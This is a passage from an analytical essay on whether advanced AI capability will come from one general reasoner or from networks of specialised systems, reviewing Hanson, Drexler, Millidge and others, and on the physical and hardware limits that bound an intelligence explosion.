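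The claim that specialists need fewer resources mostly holds. A system that contains a complete version of each specialist cannot match the protein specialist using only the resources that specialist needs. It can match two specialists with about the resources they need together, or with fewer if sharing saves more than routing uses.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to build the strongest specialists available and, where necessary, combine them in systems "whose coordination is engineered rather than assumed". Such a system could look general to its users, but it would depend heavily on good coordination. In arguing for specialisation, they say little about how to achieve this.

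### Speed of adaptation as a replacement for AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as an alternative to AGI. SAI can learn to exceed humans at anything humans do, and can learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They sort existing definitions of AGI by which tasks count and by whether a system must perform them immediately or may learn them. They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable. They think OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, fails because testing it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

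They would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This avoids a checklist of existing abilities, but someone still has to choose the new tasks and decide how well the system must do them. Suppose one system reaches expert level in ten hours and then stops improving, while another takes twenty hours but goes on to perform far better. The first learns faster, but many users would prefer the second. They also don't define a task's utility, so they have not fully met their own demand for a measurable goal.

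Judging systems by how fast they learn may even favour breadth, because a learner that already knows a lot has less left to learn. LeCun tells Manyika that a generic model trained on plentiful data from many sources should be a good starting point for a field where data are scarce. The paper similarly favours self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and world models, which predict how actions change a situation. Both provide knowledge that many later specialities can use. An SAI built this way would look much like a general reasoner on the acquisition reading.

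Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that today's language models are the best route. These models produce text one piece at a time, and LeCun argues that their errors accumulate. If each piece is wrong with probability e, the chance that all n pieces are correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. For 5,000 pieces and an error rate of 0.1%, that is about 0.7%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that one error spoils the whole answer, so it is too pessimistic for a model that checks and corrects its work.

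Such models are nevertheless weak at adapting. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, is quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* as saying that current models are strong at code and mathematics but still cannot learn from experience.

### Armstrong's conjecture

SAI depends on the idea that an adaptable system can turn itself into a good specialist. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned this idea in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). No free lunch theorems rule out a system that does well in all environments, but nobody needs such a system. Armstrong asked whether a stricter theorem might hold, under which any system competent in many domains would be hopelessly weak in each compared with a specialist.

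Armstrong still believed that general intelligence was possible, but thought the record of AI since 1956 should lower people's confidence in it. Programs had mastered chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without any general understanding. This evidence is much weaker now that one language model can write programs, draft letters and do advanced mathematics.

Armstrong's model of how specialists could win is still useful. It scores a system from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and defines its power as the product of the three scores. Suppose that the following designs are equally hard to build:

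| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

Because the scores are multiplied, any weakness lowers a design's power, yet the most lopsided design is still the most powerful. This result depends on assuming equal difficulty. If the same effort could produce a system with scores of 14, 14 and 14, its power would be 2,744, making the balanced design the most powerful.

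Armstrong also supposed that different kinds of intelligence combine badly, so that joining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) to a spatial one (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5). The pair's power is then 2,205, less than the 2,500 each member has alone. With perfect cooperation they would reach (100, 100, 5), or 50,000. The conjecture therefore counts against networks of specialists as much as against general reasoners, since both have to combine different abilities.

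In the comments on Armstrong's essay, the cryptographer Wei Dai objected that people successfully specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution had produced no specialist. If building a general intelligence and letting it specialise were a poor strategy, this success would need another explanation. Armstrong answered that a minimum of understanding and planning might achieve a lot, and that human power accumulated slowly over generations. That is a fair point about how far individual ability extends, but it does not support the strongest version of the conjecture, because human specialists in chemical engineering are far from hopeless.

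### Millidge's trade-off curve

Many designs are possible between Armstrong's hopeless generalist and a general reasoner with no disadvantage. The AI researcher Beren Millidge describes them as points on a trade-off curve in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023).

An agent at the flexible end of the spectrum has three separate parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that searches for the best action. Replacing the reward function lets the agent pursue a new goal without relearning how the world works, but it must do a computationally intensive search for every decision.

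Many systems avoid the computation that planning requires by learning a policy, which maps situations directly to actions. A policy in effect stores the results of planning in advance, much as Alice memorised her routes through town while Beth studied the map. It takes little computation to use, but it may be useless when the goal changes. Developers can specialise a system further by training it for only one reward, but it may then never learn facts that would matter for other goals.

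Millidge concludes that full generality requires prohibitive resources, while specialising in one or a few things takes relatively few. Humans and powerful neural networks both fall in between. The future depends on how much efficiency a system at AGI's level of ability would lose for each gain in breadth.

Small differences in slope can have large effects. If each doubling of the number of fields a system covers raises its cost per task by 1%, then after ten doublings, or about a thousand fields, it costs about 10% more per task than a specialist. Many users would pay that for the convenience. If each doubling raises the cost by 50%, the same breadth makes every task about 58 times as expensive, and hardly anyone would use the general system for routine work.

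Millidge therefore allows for a single fully general system, several general systems or a very large number of highly specialised ones, depending on the slope of the curve and on which resources are scarcest. A system can also move along the curve, planning from scratch when a task is new and learning a policy that takes little compute to run once the task has recurred often enough to justify the training.

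## The case that capability lies in a network and not in one mind

Millidge's curve is about how much breadth to build into a single system. Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler expect advanced capability to belong to a large collection of systems, none of which has to be especially broad. Their doubts about a single dominant mind do not extend to an intelligence explosion, since both expect AI to bring very rapid change.

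### Hanson's stock of tools

Hanson treats "intelligence" as just a name for average ability across many mental tasks. Humans are good at these tasks because evolution gave the brain many well-honed modules, and software improves as programmers build up their own libraries of modules. A system that does well over a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve its intelligence. Hanson compares a project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith forging "industry".

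People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson argues that this pattern need not come from a single general ability, because separate modules would also produce it if each task used many of them. Suppose the brain had 100 modules whose quality varied independently from person to person, and each task drew equally on a random 50. Two tasks would share 25 modules on average, so people's scores on them would correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5.

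If capability consists of many modules, progress comes mostly from many small innovations by many firms. In one of the first posts of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson considered the alternative, using an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, which can in turn help improve the first. UberTool plans to find a set of tools that improve each other quickly, keep the gains to itself, and emerge when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson thought that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out soon. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

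In a passage from *The Age of Em*, quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson considers a scenario in which one AI system and a small team start with tiny resources and find a big innovation in software architecture. He asks why they would then innovate faster than everyone else combined. If better software makes it easier to write better software, people outside the project benefit too. Secrecy stops rivals from copying the project, but the project also loses revenue it could have used to grow.

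How much this objection matters depends on relative growth rates. A project that starts with a millionth of the capability of the rest of the world needs about 20 more doublings than the rest to catch up. That takes about 20 years if the project doubles every six months and everyone else doubles every year, but only about 20 days if the project doubles every day. Hanson gives good reasons to expect a modest difference in growth rates, but the difference could still be very large if an AI can improve itself in hours and others cannot copy it.

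Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It narrows if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or need to buy inputs from each other. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than early life did mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added, among other things, that competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance.

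Hanson (2023) argued in *What are reasonable AI fears?* that it is rare for an advance to be very sudden, to improve many abilities, or to produce a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long, so an advance with all three properties is rarer still. If one advance in ten had each property, and the properties were independent, one in a thousand would have all three. But they may not be independent, since a better general learning method would improve many abilities and could also cause a sudden jump.

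Hanson still expects rapid change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting a transition to an economy dominated by AI, perhaps followed within a year or two by a transition to even faster growth. He predicts from earlier transitions that the next one will take roughly a decade, which he thinks is enough time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. The essay questions what justifies extending the trend. A trend based on at most three earlier cases is a weak guide to how long the next transition will last.

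### Drexler's services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) presents the fullest alternative to the single mind, a model it calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which can be a person or another program. Translating a letter is a service, and so is spotting pedestrians for the program that steers a car. Complex services call on simpler ones.

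Drexler separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly, and an expert for performing well. A human brain both learns and performs, but AI developers routinely use one system to train another, and the trained system doesn't have to keep learning. Developers can also pool experience. A thousand self-driving cars together collect a year's worth of driving in under nine hours, and each can then download what the training system learned from all of them.

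Drexler describes general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. A system can develop a capability without having it itself. For example, a service that builds chess programs does not need to be able to play chess. A collection of services is therefore general if it can develop whatever new services its clients want. The inclusion argument relies on the same ability to acquire skills, but Drexler attributes that ability to many development services working together.

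Drexler also thinks that an all-purpose agent would offer buyers little extra. No single task requires every competence, and companies and armies want particular jobs done well. With separate services, a client can compare rival proposals, have an independent system criticise them, and reuse components that have passed tests. He concedes that such services would make all-purpose agents easier to build, and that some people will want to build them anyway.

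### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

In Good's argument, a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. Drexler gets the same feedback from a research process in which no system modifies itself:

1. Research services look for better training methods, network designs and chips.
2. Builder services combine the results with existing components and train systems for particular tasks.
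3. Testing services measure how well the new systems work.
4. Some of the new systems are better researchers, builders or testers, and developers use them in the next round.

These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires universal competence. People can take part at any stage, though Drexler expects them to move from technical work to describing what they want and judging the results. If services do 90% of the work, the same human effort produces ten times as much, and if they do 99%, it produces a hundred times as much. Drexler sees no obvious limit to this increase.

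Drexler complains that people have grown complacent because they assume an intelligence explosion must wait for an agent that can improve itself. He thinks the mechanisms that could produce an explosion are already operating. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists as one lesson of his recent writing that recursive improvement looks much more inevitable than "recursive self-improvement". If he is right, banning self-modifying agents would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

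### Whether tasks divide into services

The AI researcher Richard Ngo agrees with much of this for the near term. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he expects that services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system exists, but that unified agents will eventually overtake the services.

One reason is that many tasks do not divide neatly. To write comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and constantly revise it. It is hard to see how one service could have understood the ideas while another wrote the comments. A unified system may well have internal parts, but Ngo expects parts that training discovers to outperform parts whose jobs humans can specify.

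Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, similarly concludes from deep learning that training one system on a whole task works better than assembling it from designed pieces. Hanson quotes this objection in *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Shah thinks services will come first, because structured approaches need less computation, but that a single agent will then outperform them at most tasks.

Drexler anticipated part of this objection. A system that learns to drive only on roads may rarely see a child run after a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so he recommends giving it a separate model of human behaviour trained on many settings. The example shows the value of broad training, but a single model trained on both roads and playgrounds would have the same advantage.

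Another objection is that people reuse most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If AI services do too, merging them may be more efficient. In the extreme case, one learning algorithm could provide every service. A company could still use that algorithm to train a translator and a chip designer and give each a limited job, so sharing an algorithm would not by itself turn the services into one agent. But building an all-purpose agent would then take little extra effort, so Drexler could no longer argue that it is much harder to build than a set of services.

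Integrated planning might also give a single agent an advantage. The blogger Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes, gives the example of a project to cure cancer. Under Drexler's scheme, people use AI to divide the project into narrower goals and check that each is acceptable. An agent that planned the whole project would not have to wait for them and might finish hours or months sooner. Ngo adds that a service able to combine other services for unfamiliar tasks would need to understand the world broadly and carry out long plans. Drexler could divide that service into smaller ones too, but Ngo doubts that the result would be competitive.

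Hanson defends Drexler by comparing AI services to firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant companies. Economists have since found that firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main decisions, or what is hard to specify in a contract, and to buy the rest. Hanson expects AI services to merge only for similar reasons. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves open how large the merged services would be, because contracts and coordination may be much easier for AI systems than for people.

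### Drexler's model after large language models

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Its author had the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy.

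When Drexler revisited the report in 2023, he acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that language models had significantly weakened his argument that putting many abilities into one system would be too complex. He saw little need for general agents, but now thought that people would probably develop them.

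Drexler still thought his framework fitted the evidence. Companies adapt general models to narrow tasks with further training and instructions, and combine them with other tools. General ability makes specialised systems easier to produce. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity", which people can direct through structured workflows. This view keeps his claim about how people can use advanced AI but gives up much of his forecast about how developers would build it. If every service is a copy of the same general model with different instructions, the network consists of general reasoners in specialised roles.

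### Is general intelligence compact?

Critics of Hanson and Drexler assume that much of what makes a system capable is common to many tasks. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* presents two hypotheses on this issue. The first is that general intelligence is compact, meaning that some single method works efficiently on most real-world problems. The second is that it is an ensemble, meaning that no such method exists and a general reasoner works by choosing, creating and combining many narrow methods.

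Whether intelligence is compact or an ensemble affects how fast a takeoff could be. In a system that works in 100 fields, an innovation that raises performance by 10% may help in all 100 if intelligence is compact. If intelligence is an ensemble, the innovation may help in only one field, raising average performance by 0.1%. The essay concludes that takeoff would be considerably slower in the second case, and that strongly superhuman AI might not be worth paying for. The latter conclusion depends partly on the value of better predictions, which falls off quickly in activities like selling insurance, but a small improvement can be worth a great deal where the best competitor takes nearly the whole market.

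Even an ensemble could improve explosively in the few fields that AI research uses, as Chalmers's version of Good's argument allows. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not enough for superintelligence. Many people infer that superintelligence across all fields would soon follow such automation, but this inference is much safer if intelligence is compact.

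The brain provides evidence for both hypotheses. Damage to one region can leave an adult able to recognise objects but not faces, and a very rare condition does the reverse. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Yet in blind people the visual cortex can take on other work, such as reading Braille or echolocation.

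These findings are compatible if Cannell is right that one general method produces most of the brain's specialised circuits. The learning method would then be compact, while the skills it produces would be a collection of specialised ones. A better learning method could help in every field, but the system would still need data and time to learn each one.

### How the debaters' predictions turned out

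In 2023, one reader read the roughly 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and scored the predictions that events had tested. The reader judged which man's view would have left a believer less surprised by those events.

| Subject | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | Better in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand | Promising | Almost no chance of working | Yudkowsky |
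| AI or software copies of human brains first | Brain copies slightly more likely | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Sharing knowledge between AI systems | Easier as designs converge | Very difficult | Hanson |
| Sharing improved methods | They will spread | They will mostly stay put | Hanson |
| Computation | A major source of progress | Much less important than algorithms | Hanson |
| Accumulated human knowledge | Essential | Largely replaceable by a better design | Unclear |
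| Insights needed | Many small ones | A few big ones | Unclear |

The overall verdict was that Hanson had done a little better. By late 2026, some of these judgements need revising.

Yudkowsky was more surprisingly wrong about computation. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But progress has relied heavily on more hardware, though software has also improved. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency triples, hardware accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. If software efficiency instead grows 60-fold a year, which is MIRI's highest estimate, hardware accounts for only 28%. The two contributions are hard to separate, because researchers needed large computers to find and test many of the better algorithms.

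Hanson was right that designs would converge. Most leading language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, and a published improvement to it can spread quickly. Sharing knowledge directly between models is harder. Developers can merge two models by averaging their parameters, but this works best when the models share much of their training history. Developers more often train one model on another's outputs.

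The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge is mixed. Language models depend on human writing, as Hanson would expect, but developers then also reward them for correct answers, including answers to problems for which no person has written out a solution.

Yudkowsky's view has gained the most support on breadth, because single models now cover so many fields. Hanson thought in 2019 that AI was probably at least a century away, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. That forecast now looks far too long.

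Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project would leave the rest of the world behind. In late 2026, several companies have models of similar ability. This fits Hanson's view better, although a handful of companies is much more concentrated than the broad economy of tool makers he described. Yudkowsky could still be right, because his prediction is about what happens once AI can improve itself with little human help. Hanson's small lead in the debate has therefore mostly disappeared. He better predicted what AI development would require and how methods would spread, while Yudkowsky better predicted how much a single system would be able to do.

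### General capability from many agents

Recent work has revived the network view using agents based on language models. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general by itself. Their example is a group of agents that produces a financial report none of them could produce alone. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a coordinator assembles the report.

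Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, expect economics to favour such groups because the best general model costs too much for most tasks. Suppose the general model costs $1 per task, a specialist that can handle 90% of tasks costs 5 cents, and choosing between them costs 1 cent. The network then costs an average of 15.5 cents per task. If the price of the general model falls to 10 cents, the network's average cost falls to 6.5 cents, but it saves much less. If the general model costs 10 cents and choosing costs 5 cents, the network costs slightly more than using the general model for everything. In all three cases, the network needs the general model for the remaining 10% of tasks.

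A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing. To detect one, Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide enough range of fields. The change could be gradual, or sudden if a better program for distributing tasks is introduced. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) supports the possibility of sudden change with a mathematical model in which better routing or less noisy communication can tip a population of agents into system-wide coordination, although no agent has changed. Tests of individual agents would miss this. The quality of the agents still matters, since crude ones can sustain a coder and a reviewer but not a whole organisation.

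Most existing systems are far from this sort of collective. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) requires a society of agents to have a large population and sustained interactions that produce new collective behaviour, so two or three agents negotiating a price do not qualify. Commercial chatbots serve vast numbers of people, but they form no lasting relationships and do not influence each other over time.

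Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect the intelligence explosion to be social. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. They expect billions of people and a larger number of AI agents to form institutions that are likewise more capable than any member. An agent with a difficult problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results.

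Evans and colleagues also find something like a society inside individual models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, it starts to produce internal debates in which different perspectives question and correct each other. They report that encouraging these debates improved accuracy on hard problems, which suggests that the debates themselves help the model reach correct answers. This is evidence that discussion helps reasoning, but because the whole debate takes place within one model, it is also evidence that a single general reasoner can supply all the participants.

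## The case that physical limits leave room for an explosion

Good imagined one machine pulling ahead of everything else, while Evans and colleagues, like Drexler, expect many systems to improve together. Both kinds of system would run on physical computers, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy or matter can provide. Most people who expect an intelligence explosion accept this, but argue that the limits are so far above today's computers that AI could transform the world long before reaching them.

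The AI theorist Marcus Hutter gave an early version of this argument in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). The laws of physics probably rule out infinite progress in a finite time, but computers are so far from the physical limits that converting the planet into the best possible computer would still produce a vastly different world. Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter computes more and more efficiently, from an outward explosion, in which more and more matter becomes computers.

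### Four limits and their formulas

| Limit | Formula | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | heat ≥ kT ln 2 | Heat released when a computer erases one bit |
| Margolus–Levitin | rate ≤ 2E/πħ | Operations per second in a system with energy E |
| Bremermann | rate ≤ mc²/h | Bits per second that a mass m can process |
| Bekenstein | bits ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | Information in a sphere of radius R containing energy E |

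Here T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and ħ is h divided by 2π.

Landauer's limit applies to operations that lose information. The operation AND, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, and the output doesn't show which. The laws of physics do not destroy information, so the information missing from the output must go somewhere else, usually into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, erasing one bit releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

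Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a quantum system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state. A computer must make such a change whenever it flips a bit, so each joule in the machine supports at most 6 × 10³³ operations per second. Dividing the energy among more components doesn't raise this total, because each component then runs more slowly.

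*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) treats a similar figure, 3.3 × 10³³ operations per joule, as the limit on energy efficiency. But the theorem concerns energy present in the computer, and the computer can reuse the same joule until it escapes as heat.

Hans Bremermann had earlier proposed a similar limit of about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the quantum uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem avoids this problem and gives a limit four times as high.

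Bekenstein's bound limits the memory of a one-litre sphere containing one kilogram of matter to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound for its size, and ordinary matter stays far below it.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd calculated what these limits would allow an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all the energy in its mass were used for computation, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd estimated its memory from the entropy of hot radiation filling the same volume, which gives about 2 × 10³¹ bits. Compressing the laptop into a black hole would leave its speed unchanged but reduce its memory to about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and the black hole would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

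These figures have little practical use, because nobody knows how to build such a machine. It would contain plasma at roughly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also have to correct its errors and shed the resulting heat through its surface. Even with only one error in ten billion operations, it would have to radiate 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would use up the energy equivalent of its entire mass in less than a nanosecond.

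Lloyd's more modest computer stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But reading 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years.

*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity lowers the ultimate laptop's speed limit by a factor of a thousand if it works in parallel, and by a factor of a billion if it works step by step. Even the lower limit would allow more than 10⁴¹ operations per second. Limits on energy and heat matter sooner.

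### How reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit

In the 1950s John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer showed that this is false for operations that a computer can undo, such as NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible operations, so in principle computing need not release any heat.

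The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which remain unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original state. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results until it has an answer. It can then copy the answer into blank memory and run the computation backwards to clear the intermediate results.

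Running backwards roughly doubles the number of operations, and storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. The computer also has to work slowly. In a simple circuit, making each step ten times slower cuts the heat per step about tenfold. Producing the same output then takes ten times as many chips, which together release about a tenth of the heat. Reversible computing saves energy by using more hardware, so it makes sense only when hardware is cheap compared with energy.

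Preparing blank memory also takes energy. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) prove that a computer can copy information into blank memory with as little heat as one likes, if it works slowly enough and the energy used to prepare the memory isn't counted. If the computer has to erase that memory for reuse, Landauer's limit applies again. Running a computation backwards avoids this heat for intermediate results, but not for answers that the computer stores and later erases. An AI system that performs trillions of operations for each answer could still save a great deal of energy.

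Correcting errors also releases heat. Lloyd puts the minimum at kT ln 2 per error, so more reliable hardware can come closer to computing without heat. Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste much less energy than conventional ones. But Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, considers it uncertain when and in what form reversible computers will become available.

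### How much better chips could become

Almost all computer chips use a transistor technology called CMOS, and its limit is much closer than Landauer's. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that limit by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

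Storing a bit reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy, because heat would otherwise flip the bit too often. Even a simple operation on 4-bit numbers switches somewhere between 30 and 3,000 transistors. Wires are the tighter constraint, because transistors use less energy as they shrink, but the capacitance of a given length of wire has barely changed in over a decade.

Ho and colleagues drew many random values from plausible ranges for each quantity. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, this is about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in each direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

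Chips that do fewer kinds of work can come closer to the limit. If every transistor in an H100 worked on 16-bit operations, each operation would occupy about 148,000 of them, although a bare multiplier might need only 4,800. Many of the other transistors control the chip or support other uses. As Ho and colleagues point out, specialised chips can share control circuits among many arithmetic units but are useful for fewer tasks. Hardware designers face the same trade-off between breadth and efficiency that Millidge describes for AI systems.

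Even a 200-fold improvement would matter a great deal. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 10²⁹ 4-bit operations would need about $120 million of electricity at the H100's efficiency, but only about $600,000 at the CMOS limit.

The research organisation Forethought looks beyond CMOS. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) calculates how far conventional, irreversible computing could go:

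1. At room temperature, one joule pays for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures.
2. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and produces one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Allowing for intermediate steps brings this to about 10.
3. A perfect chip could therefore perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule.
4. Chips available in 2025 could perform about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

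Step 2 is slightly optimistic. Takahashi estimates that an operation on N-bit numbers loses N bits in an ideal design and about N log N in a more realistic one. For 8-bit numbers, that is 8 to 24 bits, and using 24 would lower the ceiling by about 0.4 orders of magnitude. Step 2 also leaves out reliability, which has a larger effect. If reliable bits need ten to a hundred times the Landauer energy, as Ho and colleagues think, the improvement shrinks to between 4.5 and 5.5 orders of magnitude, unless reversible computing offsets the extra energy.

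The figure for existing chips is still sound. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives the training speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip, due in the second half of 2026, as 3.5 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations per second. If the chip draws 2 kilowatts, that is about 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Rubin works with 4-bit numbers, and the ceiling for those is also about twice as high, so the gap is almost the same as in Forethought's calculation.

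### Energy from the Earth and the Sun

Besides making chips more efficient, people could build more of them and supply more power. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in 2025, and that this share could grow about a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these give a factor of 300,000, which Forethought counts as 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's output would add about 9 more.

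The Sun does emit the energy this estimate requires. But the solar collectors would have to cover much of the Earth or surround the Sun, and the computers would need a way to get rid of their heat. Hutter's outward explosion would involve construction on this scale, whereas an inward explosion could begin in existing data centres.

### Where the estimate for software comes from

Forethought estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. This estimate depends on a comparison with human learning rather than a law of physics. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years. Forethought assumed that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If operations in the brain and in training are comparable, human learning is 5 orders of magnitude more efficient than GPT-6's training would be.

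Human learning is unlikely to be the best possible, so Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders. These come from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, who multiply the following guesses:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more of the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
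| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning method | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication within teams | 3 to 10 times |

The guess about data has the widest range. A common rule for language models is to train on about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for each parameter. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but, at one experience per second, takes in only about 10⁹ experiences in 30 years. Brains may work differently, but we can't test whether more data would help them, because no one can study for thousands of years.

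Multiplying the guesses gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper end to 10 because some of the gains probably overlap. They acknowledge "a fair amount of guesswork" and note that the largest documented gain in training efficiency is about 2 orders of magnitude over three years.

The estimate is of how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. Cutting the compute needed for a given level of ability might be much harder, since no software can make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top expert.

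Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's estimates, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth of what Forethought had assumed. That is 3 orders of magnitude more than human learning takes, instead of 5, so Forethought's method now gives about 10 orders of magnitude of room for software improvements. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and at that rate it would reach 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2029.

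This correction still assumes that each of the model's operations is as useful as one in a brain. If they are less useful, software has more room to improve. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for many of the newest leading models, so some of them may have used more than GPT-6 Astra.

Forethought adds up the orders of magnitude for different kinds of intelligence explosion:

| What AI improves | Forethought's total | With GPT-6 Astra's compute |
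|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | 10 |
| Software and chip design | 18 | 16 |
| Software, chip design and chip production, with energy from Earth | 23 | 21 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 30 |

The software estimates are therefore the least certain part of every total. But even if we cautiously assume that software can only match human learning and chips can only reach the CMOS limit, effective compute could rise by about 5 orders of magnitude, on top of any growth in the number of chips.

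### Physical limits on economic growth

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply the same kind of argument to the economy. They define explosive growth as growth above 30% a year and ask whether physics would prevent it once AI can do most human work.

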